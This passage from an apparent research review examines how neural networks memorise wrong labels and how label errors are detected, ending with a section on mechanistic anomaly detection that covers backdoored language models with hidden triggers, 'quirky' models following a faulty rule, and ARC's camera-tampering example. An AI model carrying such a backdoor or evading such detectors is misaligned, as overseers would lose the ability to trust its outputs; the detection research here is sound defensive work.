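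Their networks also differed in ways that could affect the division. Doshi and colleagues' main experiments used a squaring activation and squared error, while Liu and Lu used ReLU and cross-entropy. Liu and Lu also found fewer strongly periodic neurons at higher noise rates. The division is probably fairly clean when the network has enough correct labels to form strong waves, and blurs as their number falls. Neither study varied these conditions one by one to find out which matters most.

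Even in Doshi and colleagues' networks, the two groups of neurons were not completely independent. Without strong weight decay, the non-periodic neurons, which store exceptions, also supported the rule by helping to cancel the leftover terms of the wave solution. This barely affects accuracy, which depends only on the highest logit, but it does affect the loss.

The IPR is also limited on multiplication, where selecting neurons by periodicity brought no noticeable improvement but selecting them by strength did. Power and colleagues explain that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. A network could therefore use the same waves for multiplication, but they would look irregular when its weights are listed in ordinary numerical order.

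### Storing samples or storing features

The periodic weights reveal the rule, but the residual weights do not show how the network stores an exception. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) examined stored samples in an even smaller network. This network is trained to reproduce its input, and its training data has no wrong labels.

Each input is a list of 10,000 features, of which about ten are active on average, scaled to a length of 1. The network compresses this list into two numbers and tries to restore it:

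h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Two numbers cannot hold 10,000 independent features, but a network can use superposition, which gives several features overlapping directions in the same small space. This works because few features are active at once and ReLU can suppress most of the interference.

Henighan and colleagues varied the number of training samples. With few samples, the directions of individual features looked disordered, but the samples sat at the corners of a regular polygon when plotted by their two hidden numbers. Each sample had its own direction, whichever features it contained.

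The geometry explains how this works as a look-up. Suppose that T samples have no features in common and lie at distance r from the centre of the polygon. The network can then restore sample i as a weighted mixture of all the training samples, in which sample j has the weight

max(h_i · h_j − t, 0),

where the biases set the threshold t. The product h_i · h_j is r² for the sample itself and r² cos(360°/T) for its nearest neighbours. If t equals the neighbours' value, every other sample gets a weight of zero, and the network restores sample i exactly when r²(1 − cos(360°/T)) = 1. Five samples need r ≈ 1.2, and 100 samples need r ≈ 22.5. With unlimited precision, the network could store any number of such samples, but the weights would have to keep growing.

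This is a look-up, but no neuron is dedicated to a particular sample. All the samples share the same two hidden numbers, and the network distinguishes them by angle. Switching off one hidden number would disturb almost every sample. Failing to find dedicated neurons is therefore not evidence that a network has no look-up.

With thousands of samples, the network instead gave five of the 10,000 features clear directions, arranged as a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. At sample counts in between, the arrangement was messy, and the loss on new inputs rose before falling again. This pattern, called double descent, can also appear as a network grows. In Liu and Lu's experiments, error on new sums was high for networks just wide enough to fit all their labels, then fell as width increased further.

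Henighan and colleagues published other researchers' comments and follow-up experiments alongside their own work. Marius Hobbhahn found double descent again with a tenth as many features, and also when he used other loss functions or added a ReLU between the layers. Adam Jermyn reproduced the three regimes, but his network began to store features at about 20,000 samples instead of 5,000. Neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could explain the difference.

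Jermyn also tested what determines when the network switches from samples to features. Changing the weight decay did not move the switch, which counts against the idea that it happens when the weights can no longer grow enough to store more samples. The switch depended on how often features were active, and came when each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set, however rare the feature was. This pattern was less exact in networks with more hidden numbers.

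A falling loss is weak evidence that the network has learned useful features. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, repeated the experiment with 1,000 features and found that test loss peaked at 500 samples. At 40,000 samples it had fallen to 0.9932, still slightly above the 0.9924 obtained by always outputting the average training sample. The evidence for stored features therefore has to come from the pentagon in the weights rather than the second fall in loss.

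Jermyn's last experiment comes closest to the case of an outlier in ordinary data. One sample appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, which was large enough for the network to learn features. The network stored that sample next to four features, in the place a fifth feature would normally have taken. This did not happen when a sample appeared only two or three times. The repeated sample and the features shared the same two hidden numbers, so the network used one mechanism to store both an individual case and general features.

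## Transformers trained on wrong sums and wrong relations

Du and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers and to answer questions about invented people, with a few wrong answers in the training data. This is the most direct test so far of whether a network bypasses its normal computation when it gives a memorised answer. The researchers knew both tasks' intermediate steps in advance, so they could look for them inside the network.

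A language transformer splits text into tokens, which here are single digits, words or names, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a fully connected part then processes the result. Both add their output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. The network predicts the first token of its answer from the vector of the question's last token.

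### Two tasks with known steps

In the addition task, the network reads two numbers between 1000 and 4999 and writes their sum digit by digit. Each wrong answer differs from the true sum in all four digits, so the network can't get any of its digits by adding.

The relational task uses three groups of 20 people and 20 relations. If Drew is Adam's mentor and Drew has a crush on Helen, the answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" is Helen. Drew is the bridge entity, the person the network has to identify to reach the answer. The training data contains 4,000 sentences that each state one true fact, along with two-hop questions, some with a random person as the answer.

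| | Addition | Two-hop relations |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 8 |
| Numbers per token vector | 256 | 256 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 4 |
| Training questions | 40,000 | 6,400 |
| Wrong answers (5%) | 2,000 | 320 |
| New questions for testing | 10,000 | 1,600 |

By the end of training, both networks reproduced nearly all the wrong answers in their training data and answered nearly all new questions correctly. Results were similar when 10% of the training answers were wrong and, for addition, when 2% were wrong.

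The researchers analysed only the first token of each answer, a digit that largely decides the rest. When they gave the network a mislabelled sum followed by the correct first digit, it completed the true answer almost perfectly, although it had never trained on that answer. The memorised answers are therefore fragile, but a look-up could be just as fragile if it needed the first digit of the wrong answer to retrieve the rest.

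### The true answer comes first

By step 4,000 of 12,000, the addition network gave the true first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums. It began switching to the wrong digits only after step 5,000. The relational network went through the same two stages, though it never answered all the mislabelled questions correctly. Before memorisation began, both networks did about as well on mislabelled questions as on new ones.

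Networks trained on modular addition fitted wrong answers first, and Du and colleagues do not claim that networks always learn the rule first. The tasks probably explain why the order differs between modular and ordinary addition. Ordinary addition has only 16 pairs of leading digits, so each pair occurs in about 2,500 training sums. If the leading digits are 3 and 4, the true sum always starts with 7 or 8. Thousands of samples therefore push the weights in similar directions from the start, which doesn't happen in modular addition.

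### Reading the true answer midway

Du and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the addition network computes for a mislabelled sum. This method feeds the residual stream after a middle layer straight into the network's output step, skipping the remaining layers. After the third of the four layers (layer 2, counting from 0), the lens gave the true first digit for about 50% of mislabelled sums and the wrong digit from the training label for about 10%. After the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

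If a look-up took over in the first layers, the true digit would not be readable at layer 2. The 10% is also close to chance. A wrong answer can start with any of seven digits, so if half the readings are correct, about 7% of all readings should match the wrong answer's first digit by chance.

However, the network could reach 50% by layer 2 without finishing the sum, because adding the two leading digits and ignoring any carry gives the right first digit about half the time. The normal computation is evidently under way, but it may still be incomplete when the last layer changes the answer.

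For the relational task, Du and colleagues trained linear probes instead. At layer 5, a probe identified the true answer to more than 30% of mislabelled questions, compared with 5% by guessing. The answers to new questions became readable at layer 2 and the memorised wrong answers at layer 4. The probes were tested on only 64 mislabelled questions, so the 30% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, but it is still far above chance.

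A probe might compute the answer from the question instead of reading it from the model. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, as it added three-digit numbers. Their probes recovered the first digit of the true sum with more than 90% accuracy in the late layers, on a set where the model got half the sums wrong. Probes could already recover the digits of both input numbers at layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy, but could recover the sum only in much later layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded earlier. The researchers conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the sum. Gemma's errors were its own mistakes rather than wrong answers it had memorised, so the experiment supports the probing method more than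 the finding.

Du and colleagues' results fit an override, and they are clearer than the equivalent probe results for image classifiers.

### Overlapping circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour by itself. Du and colleagues looked for one circuit behind the correct answers to new questions and another behind the memorised wrong answers. They started from activation patching, which runs the network on one question but replaces some activations with those from another run. They measured how much of the normal output survives as

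faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupt) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupt),

where ℓ is the logit of the original answer. If this logit is 10 in the normal run, 2 in the run on the other question and 8 after patching, the faithfulness is 0.75.

Patching every connection separately would take too long, so Du and colleagues used an approximation called edge attribution patching. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient at the component that receives it. On both tasks, the circuit for correct answers lay largely inside the circuit for memorised answers. They conclude that memorisation builds on the mechanism for the rule.

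The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because, on addition, the circuit for memorised answers included a very large share of all connections. A circuit with 80% of the connections would contain about 80% of any randomly chosen set of connections.

Circuits also overlap when tasks have little in common. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and fully connected blocks for six tasks in five language models. With one common method, circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of the components found in either. Switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but they varied between examples. In the median case, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit recurred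 in at least half of the examples.

This variation between inputs matters for memorised answers because, if each wrong sum depended on its own few neurons, a search over all 2,000 sums could merge those neurons into one large circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) likewise found that importance scores vary between inputs even when researchers calculate them exactly.

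The approximation can also miss connections altogether. Suppose a later neuron outputs max(z − 1, 0), and a connection raises z from 0 to 3. The output rises by 2, but the slope at z = 0 is zero, so the connection gets a score of zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. On many tasks, their circuits were more faithful than those found by the basic method that Du and colleagues used, though both methods' circuits overlapped well with those found by direct patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the non-linear response of later parts of the network. A component that changes the answer for a single input could easily produce such a response.

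### Removing the person in the middle

A more direct test is to remove an intermediate result and check whether the network still gives the memorised answers. To answer a new question about the crush of Adam's mentor, the network must first identify the mentor, Drew. It could in principle produce a memorised wrong answer directly from the words of the question, without identifying Drew.

Du and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the bridge entity from the residual stream, then removed the directions that the probe used. For a single direction w of length 1, this changes the vector h to

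h′ = h − (w · h)w.

They trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the procedure until accuracy fell below 10%, which took at most three rounds. They then put the altered vector back into the network. For comparison, they removed a random direction and the average direction of the bridge entities.

Removing the bridge entity substantially lowered the probability of the memorised answers, especially at layer 2, though it harmed correct answers to new questions more. The network therefore uses a result of its normal computation even when it gives a wrong answer. This finding is stronger than the overlap between circuits because it identifies the information that both kinds of answer need.

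However, the bridge entity alone can't be enough to retrieve a wrong answer. There are 8,000 questions and 400 combinations of a bridge entity with a second relation, so an average of 16 training questions share each combination, and nearly all of them have the same, correct answer. To single out one mislabelled question, the network must also use something about Adam or the word "mentor". The bridge entity is probably one part of the information the network uses to identify the question.

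By contrast, Doshi and colleagues' networks for modular addition still gave memorised wrong answers after losing the neurons that carried the rule. Memorised answers may depend on the normal computation only when its intermediate results help distinguish between questions.

### Switching off attention heads

Du and colleagues tried to distinguish a look-up from distributed storage by switching off important attention heads, making each token attend only to itself. This should make a look-up fail outright but only weaken distributed storage.

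In the relational network, one head attended to the first person, two to the first relation and one to the second relation. Switching off any of these (the two for the first relation together) greatly reduced faithfulness for new questions, but less for memorised answers. In the addition network, two pairs of heads in the first layer had different effects:

| Heads switched off | Correct answers to new sums | Memorised wrong answers |
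|---|---|---|
| Pair attending to the thousands digits | Large drop | Smaller drop |
| Pair attending to the hundreds digits | Slight drop | Drop similar to that for the other pair |

The first digit of a true sum depends mainly on the thousands digits, but any digit can help identify a particular mislabelled sum. The results are consistent with this difference and rule out a look-up that requires every digit to match.

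These results do not rule out a look-up that accepts a partial match. Without the thousands digits, the remaining six digits allow a million combinations. With 40,000 training sums, the chance that another sum shares all six is about 4%. A look-up that added up the evidence from each digit could therefore still find most of its entries, though with a lower match score. Such a look-up is hard to distinguish from distributed storage. The small network that stored samples at the corners of a polygon also shows that a look-up doesn't need dedicated neurons.

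### One neuron and one wrong sum

For addition, Du and colleagues could trace the change to single neurons. One mislabelled training sum is 3536 + 4028 = 6108, where the true answer is 7564. At step 1,000, the network already gave the true first digit for nearly all mislabelled sums, so the researchers compared its activations then with those at the end of training. They replaced each neuron's activation in the final network with its activation from step 1,000 and measured how much support for the memorised answer fell.

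The most influential neuron for this sum responded strongly when the true answer was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The true answer here was 7,564, so the neuron's activation was high before memorisation, at 2.07. By the end of training, its activation for this sum had fallen to 0.18. Its overall pattern had become noisier but otherwise changed little, and it still helped the network with other sums.

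Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of 7 relative to that of 6. The fall of 1.89 in activation then lowers 7's lead by about 0.95, and turning a lead of 3 into a deficit of 3 would take seven neurons with similar changes. No neuron has to store "6108" or be inactive for normal sums.

Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic. The network adds by combining many neurons that each respond to a rough range of answers, and it fits a wrong sum by making exceptions in some of those responses. They show the same effect for several other wrong sums. These examples are selective, because the most influential of many neurons is bound to have changed noticeably. They therefore also tested whole layers.

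This second test replaced all the neuron activations in one layer's fully connected part with those from step 1,000, without changing any weights. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced the support for memorised answers but barely affected new sums, on which accuracy returned to 100%. The later weights could still use the old activations, so memorisation had not changed how the rest of the network used them. In the lower layers, even activations from an unrelated sum did little damage.

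The layer test would also succeed if the network had dedicated memory neurons, because those neurons would have been inactive at step 1,000 and restoring their old activations would switch them off again. The test therefore shows that the important changes are in the higher layers, but the evidence that normal neurons encode the exceptions comes from the individual activation patterns.

### Larger models and contrary findings

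The closest thing to a replication is Du and colleagues' own experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model architecture with about half a billion weights. They trained it from random weights on addition with 5% wrong answers. The logit lens again showed true answers in earlier layers and memorised ones in later layers. They did not repeat the tests on neurons and attention heads at this size. They also used no pretrained networks, which might already be able to add before training on wrong sums.

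Pretrained models give different results on where memorisation happens. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov further trained four 12-layer language models on 12 text classification tasks, with 15% of the labels wrong. They then replaced some layers with those of a model trained on the original labels. Replacing the first six layers kept mislabelled samples from moving towards their wrong class in every task, while replacing the last six did so in only a few. Experiments on image classifiers lacked this comparison. The replacements had little effect on correctly labelled samples, with an average error of 0.3% across all of them.

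This is evidence against a general rule that the last layers do the memorising. In these models, many layers together shifted a mislabelled sample from its true class to the given one. The shift happened in later layers on tasks where the model generalised better (rank correlation 0.75). The addition network got nearly every new sum right, so its late override fits this trend. On a task without such a clear rule, a network may never compute a correct answer to override.

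Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, report distinct sets of neurons for memorising and generalising. They trained models to add four numbers, but to output a fixed code whenever the last two formed one of ten chosen pairs, such as 91 and 497. On new sums ending in these pairs, the models sometimes gave the code and sometimes the sum. The neurons whose activations differed most between the two cases were concentrated in later layers. Adjusting these neurons made a GPT-2 model switch from the code to the sum in 70.3% of cases and from the sum to the code in 67.6%.

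These results conflict with Du and colleagues' less than they seem to. Many training sums can share a pair that always leads to the same code, so a network can learn to detect that pair, but a single wrong sum has no such shared pattern. A difference in activation also doesn't show that a neuron serves only one behaviour. The neuron whose activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18 would show a large difference in the same comparison, although it still contributed to normal addition.

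*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) makes the related claim that one direction in a model's activations can separate questions that require reasoning from those that require recalling facts. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts this but examines whether the direction stays the same after further training. Such a direction may not distinguish mislabelled sums from correctly labelled ones, because it may reflect what a question requires, which is the same for both.

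The findings also may not extend to higher noise rates. Du and colleagues used at most 10% wrong answers and expect generalisation to collapse as the rate rises. At a noise rate of 80%, Liu and Lu's modular addition networks contained the rule but often failed to apply it to new sums, so a memorised answer would have less to build on or override.

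## Detecting outliers from a trained network's internal behaviour

If a network processes outliers differently from other samples, measurements of its internal behaviour should distinguish them, even when nobody knows which labels are wrong. Researchers have built many detectors based on such measurements, mostly to clean up datasets.

A detector scores each training sample, giving higher scores to labels that look wrong. Researchers usually judge the scores by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled sample scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. For example, if two mislabelled samples score 9 and 5, and four correctly labelled ones score 7, 4, 2 and 1, the mislabelled sample scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/8, or about 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

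### Curvature around a picture

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measure how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the pixels change. (The curvature in the section on weight directions concerned changes in the weights.) They add a faint random pattern to the picture and compare the gradients with and without it:

Curv(x) = (1/nT) Σ_t Σ_i ‖∇ₓL(x + hvᵢ) − ∇ₓL(x)‖².

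Each entry of the pattern vᵢ is +1 or −1, and h = 0.001 makes the change tiny. The score is an average over n = 10 patterns and all T training epochs.

Garg and colleagues flipped 1% to 10% of the labels and trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted them. On MNIST, curvature detected the flipped labels with an AUC of at least 0.999 at every noise rate. For harder datasets, the table compares curvature with the network's lack of confidence in its prediction and with confident learning, which judges each sample using a network that did not train on it.

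| Dataset and noise rate | Curvature | Lack of confidence | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.974 | 0.842 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10, 4% | 0.955 | 0.818 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.929 | 0.815 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 0.909 | 0.850 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-100, 4% | 0.883 | 0.835 | 0.853 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 0.843 | 0.834 | 0.846 |

Curvature worked best when few labels were wrong, and confident learning performed as well once 10% were wrong. Curvature also resembles the memorisation score, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100, although even two unrelated lists of positive numbers would have a similarity well above zero. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) develops a theory of the connection. The connection is weaker in image generators, where *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports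 that curvature shows when a model has started to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image it trained on.

When the network was trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels. This fits the earlier calculation for near-copies, in which a tiny difference in pixels must produce a large change in the logits.

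As with curvature in the weights, a small margin may be enough to explain the high curvature of most wrong labels. With two classes, and away from the points where a ReLU unit switches on or off, the score is proportional to

[p(1 − p)]² ‖∇ₓm‖⁴,

where m is the margin and p is the probability of the predicted class. If two pictures have equally steep margins, one with a margin of 2 scores nearly 100,000 times as high as one with a margin of 8. Garg and colleagues saw this effect during training. The average curvature of the training images rose until the network began to overfit, then fell as the margins grew. They average over all epochs for this reason. The average is high for samples that spend many epochs near a decision boundary, which is likely for wrong labels because networks usually fit them late.

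### Removing neurons and adding noise

A second signal is the number of neurons or channels that researchers must switch off to change a prediction. Maini and colleagues found in 2023 that this count detected wrong labels with an AUC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 with 10% noise. In the same comparison, the AUC was 0.87 for learning time (how late in training the network learns a sample) and 0.93 for forgetting time (how soon it forgets the sample when training continues on other data). Looking at individual neurons therefore gave no clear advantage over these two measures, which use only the network's predictions.

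Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, disturb all the neurons slightly instead of switching off a few. They add random noise after each layer's non-linear rule φ:

ã = φ(z) + σξ,

where z is the layer's weighted sums, ξ is Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. They run the same picture through the network up to 1,000 times at each strength. The escape noise is the smallest σ at which the original prediction appears in at most half of the runs.

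Escape noise was lower for pictures with high memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its average also fell steadily as the share of random labels in the training set rose. Adding noise to the pixels or weights showed no such consistent trend. Ren and colleagues do not report an AUC for finding individual wrong labels, so their results can't be ranked against the other signals.

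They argue that escape noise is not just a measure of confidence, because it stayed almost constant during training while confidence rose. This rules out a simple effect of scale. Doubling all the output weights and biases makes a network more confident, but the same noise still produces the same prediction. But a sample could have a low escape noise because its margin is small compared with the effect of noise on its logits.

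In another experiment, Ren and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-10 and gave its label to a random half of another class's pictures, as if they had deleted all the trucks and relabelled half the cats as "truck". As the noise in the activations increased, pictures from the divided class moved towards the reassigned label. The network had probably kept the two groups close together internally, even though it had learned to label them differently.

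### Real labelling errors

In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive recent comparison on human labelling errors. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on noisy datasets. After 40 epochs, the networks reproduced nearly all the wrong labels.

Their detector uses the pattern of each sample's gradient. For one layer, the gradient combines the activations entering the layer, which depend on the picture, with an error signal, which depends on the label. Fitting the label shrinks the error signal, and the gradient with it. To remove this effect of size, they divide the absolute values of the gradient g by their sum:

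q(y) = |g(y)| / ‖g(y)‖₁,

where y is the label used to compute the gradient. They compare q with the average pattern for each class, then recompute it as if the picture had the label of the closest other class. If the new label fits better, they flag the sample. A cat labelled "dog" combines the activations of a cat with the error signal for "dog", so its pattern should fit better once its label is "cat".

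The table shows AUCs for a vision transformer. The feature margin compares the activations just before the output layer with the class averages.

| Labels | Share wrong | Loss, epoch 2 | Loss, epoch 40 | Feature margin, epoch 40 | Gradient pattern, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 0.990 | 0.880 | 0.912 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 40% | 0.980 | 0.757 | 0.843 | 0.965 |
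| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 0.932 | 0.799 | 0.869 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 20% | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.966 | 0.995 |

When Li and colleagues removed the flagged samples from the worst CIFAR-10N labels and trained again, accuracy on new images rose from 72.1% to 89.1%. The detector was weaker on text, with an average AUC of 0.72 across nine combinations of model and dataset.

The gradient patterns also show where in the network the true class can still be identified. When Li and colleagues used only the final features and the output probabilities, the average AUC fell from 0.957 after two epochs to 0.654 at the end of training. When they used the last four blocks of the network, it was still 0.958 at the end. In the final features, the closest class other than the given one was the true class for at most 8% of mislabelled samples, whereas the gradient pattern indicated the true class for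 39% to 93% of them, depending on the dataset and network.

This is evidence against a look-up that replaces the normal computation in the early layers, but is consistent with either an override or gradual shifts. However, these networks could already recognise many objects before they saw a wrong label, so the result may not apply to networks trained from scratch. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) also found wrong labels in medical images by comparing each sample with the classes in an intermediate layer.

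### Why detection does not prove a separate mechanism

The loss after two epochs is the simplest detector in the table and one of the best. It reached an AUC of 0.98 because the network had fitted few of the wrong labels by then. In a sample with the worst CIFAR-10N labels, 39.4% of the labels were wrong, and the network's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels. The AUC therefore does not show how the network later fitted the wrong labels.

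Other detectors rely on the same delay. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the observation that predictions for mislabelled samples stay uncertain throughout training. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) extends detectors based on the course of training to linear models and decision trees. These models have no hidden layers that could hold a separate mechanism.

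Matching samples by margin would rule out one alternative explanation, but good detection still would not prove that there are two mechanisms. In the earlier linear model with ten flipped labels, every training sample has the same margin and a single formula sets all the weights, yet a detector could pick out the flipped samples perfectly by their larger private weights.

### Why rare samples are flagged too

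Correctly labelled rare samples share many of these signals. Garg and colleagues found that the samples with the highest curvature included unusual handbags and ambiguous digits as well as mislabelled pictures. Maini and colleagues found that a small group of atypical samples contributed about as much to the gradient as all the typical ones, and so did mislabelled samples. Whether a label is wrong or just hard to predict from other samples, the network learns it late and has to use whatever distinguishes that picture from the others.

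A detector of wrong labels can have a high AUC even if it can't distinguish them from correct labels on atypical pictures. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 pictures has 500 wrong labels and 5,000 atypical pictures with correct labels. A detector that ranks both groups above all other pictures, but can't tell the two groups apart, has an AUC of about 0.95. If researchers flag both groups, only 9% of the flagged labels are wrong.

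Li and colleagues saw a related effect on CIFAR-100 with its original labels. After two epochs, their detector flagged 65% of the images the network still misclassified and 3.6% of the rest, or 9.0% overall. By epoch 40, the overall share had fallen to 1.0%. Running the detector later reduces false alarms from samples the network has not yet learned, but by then the network has also fitted the wrong labels, which makes them harder to find.

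Human labelling errors are hard to detect partly because they often occur on unusual pictures. About 50 people labelled each picture in CIFAR-10H, and Li and colleagues used one person's label, picked at random, for each picture. Of the wrong labels, 62% were on pictures where fewer than 90% of people had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels. The detector found 39% of the wrong labels on the easier pictures but only 11% to 18% on these harder ones.

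### Mechanistic anomaly detection

AI safety researchers study the more general problem of finding outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 research plan from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC aims to learn the normal reason from trusted examples and test whether it still applies to a new prediction. ARC distinguishes this from looking for unusual inputs, since a model may process an unusual input in the normal way. For example, a network might recognise a rare horse by the same features as any other horse.

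In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea on two language models that they had trained to answer correctly when a question came with one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it came with another. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to identify when a model was following the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

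No detector worked across all models and tasks. On the addition task, the average AUC over all detectors was 0.86 for one model and 0.93 for the other, and the best detectors reached 1. On the sentiment task, the averages were 0.49 and 0.53, even though both models had learned the two behaviours. Detectors did well mainly where the activations for the two kinds of prompt were clearly separated. If a detector finds no difference, that is therefore only weak evidence that a network uses a single mechanism.

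A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. In an earlier version of the test, each behaviour had a single name attached, and detection was often much easier. The detectors were probably recognising the name instead of the faulty rule.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss on each sample responds, instead of comparing activations. If two samples depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together, so a sample whose loss does not follow those of trusted samples looks anomalous. In language models with backdoors, where a hidden trigger produces a chosen response, the method's AUC was at least 0.98. Its AUC was 1 on a quirky arithmetic task, but the trusted questions were as hard as the test questions. Johnston and colleagues' best detectors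 had also reached 1 on arithmetic, in a harder test.

Backdoors are probably easier to detect than random wrong labels, because all the samples with a backdoor share a trigger.
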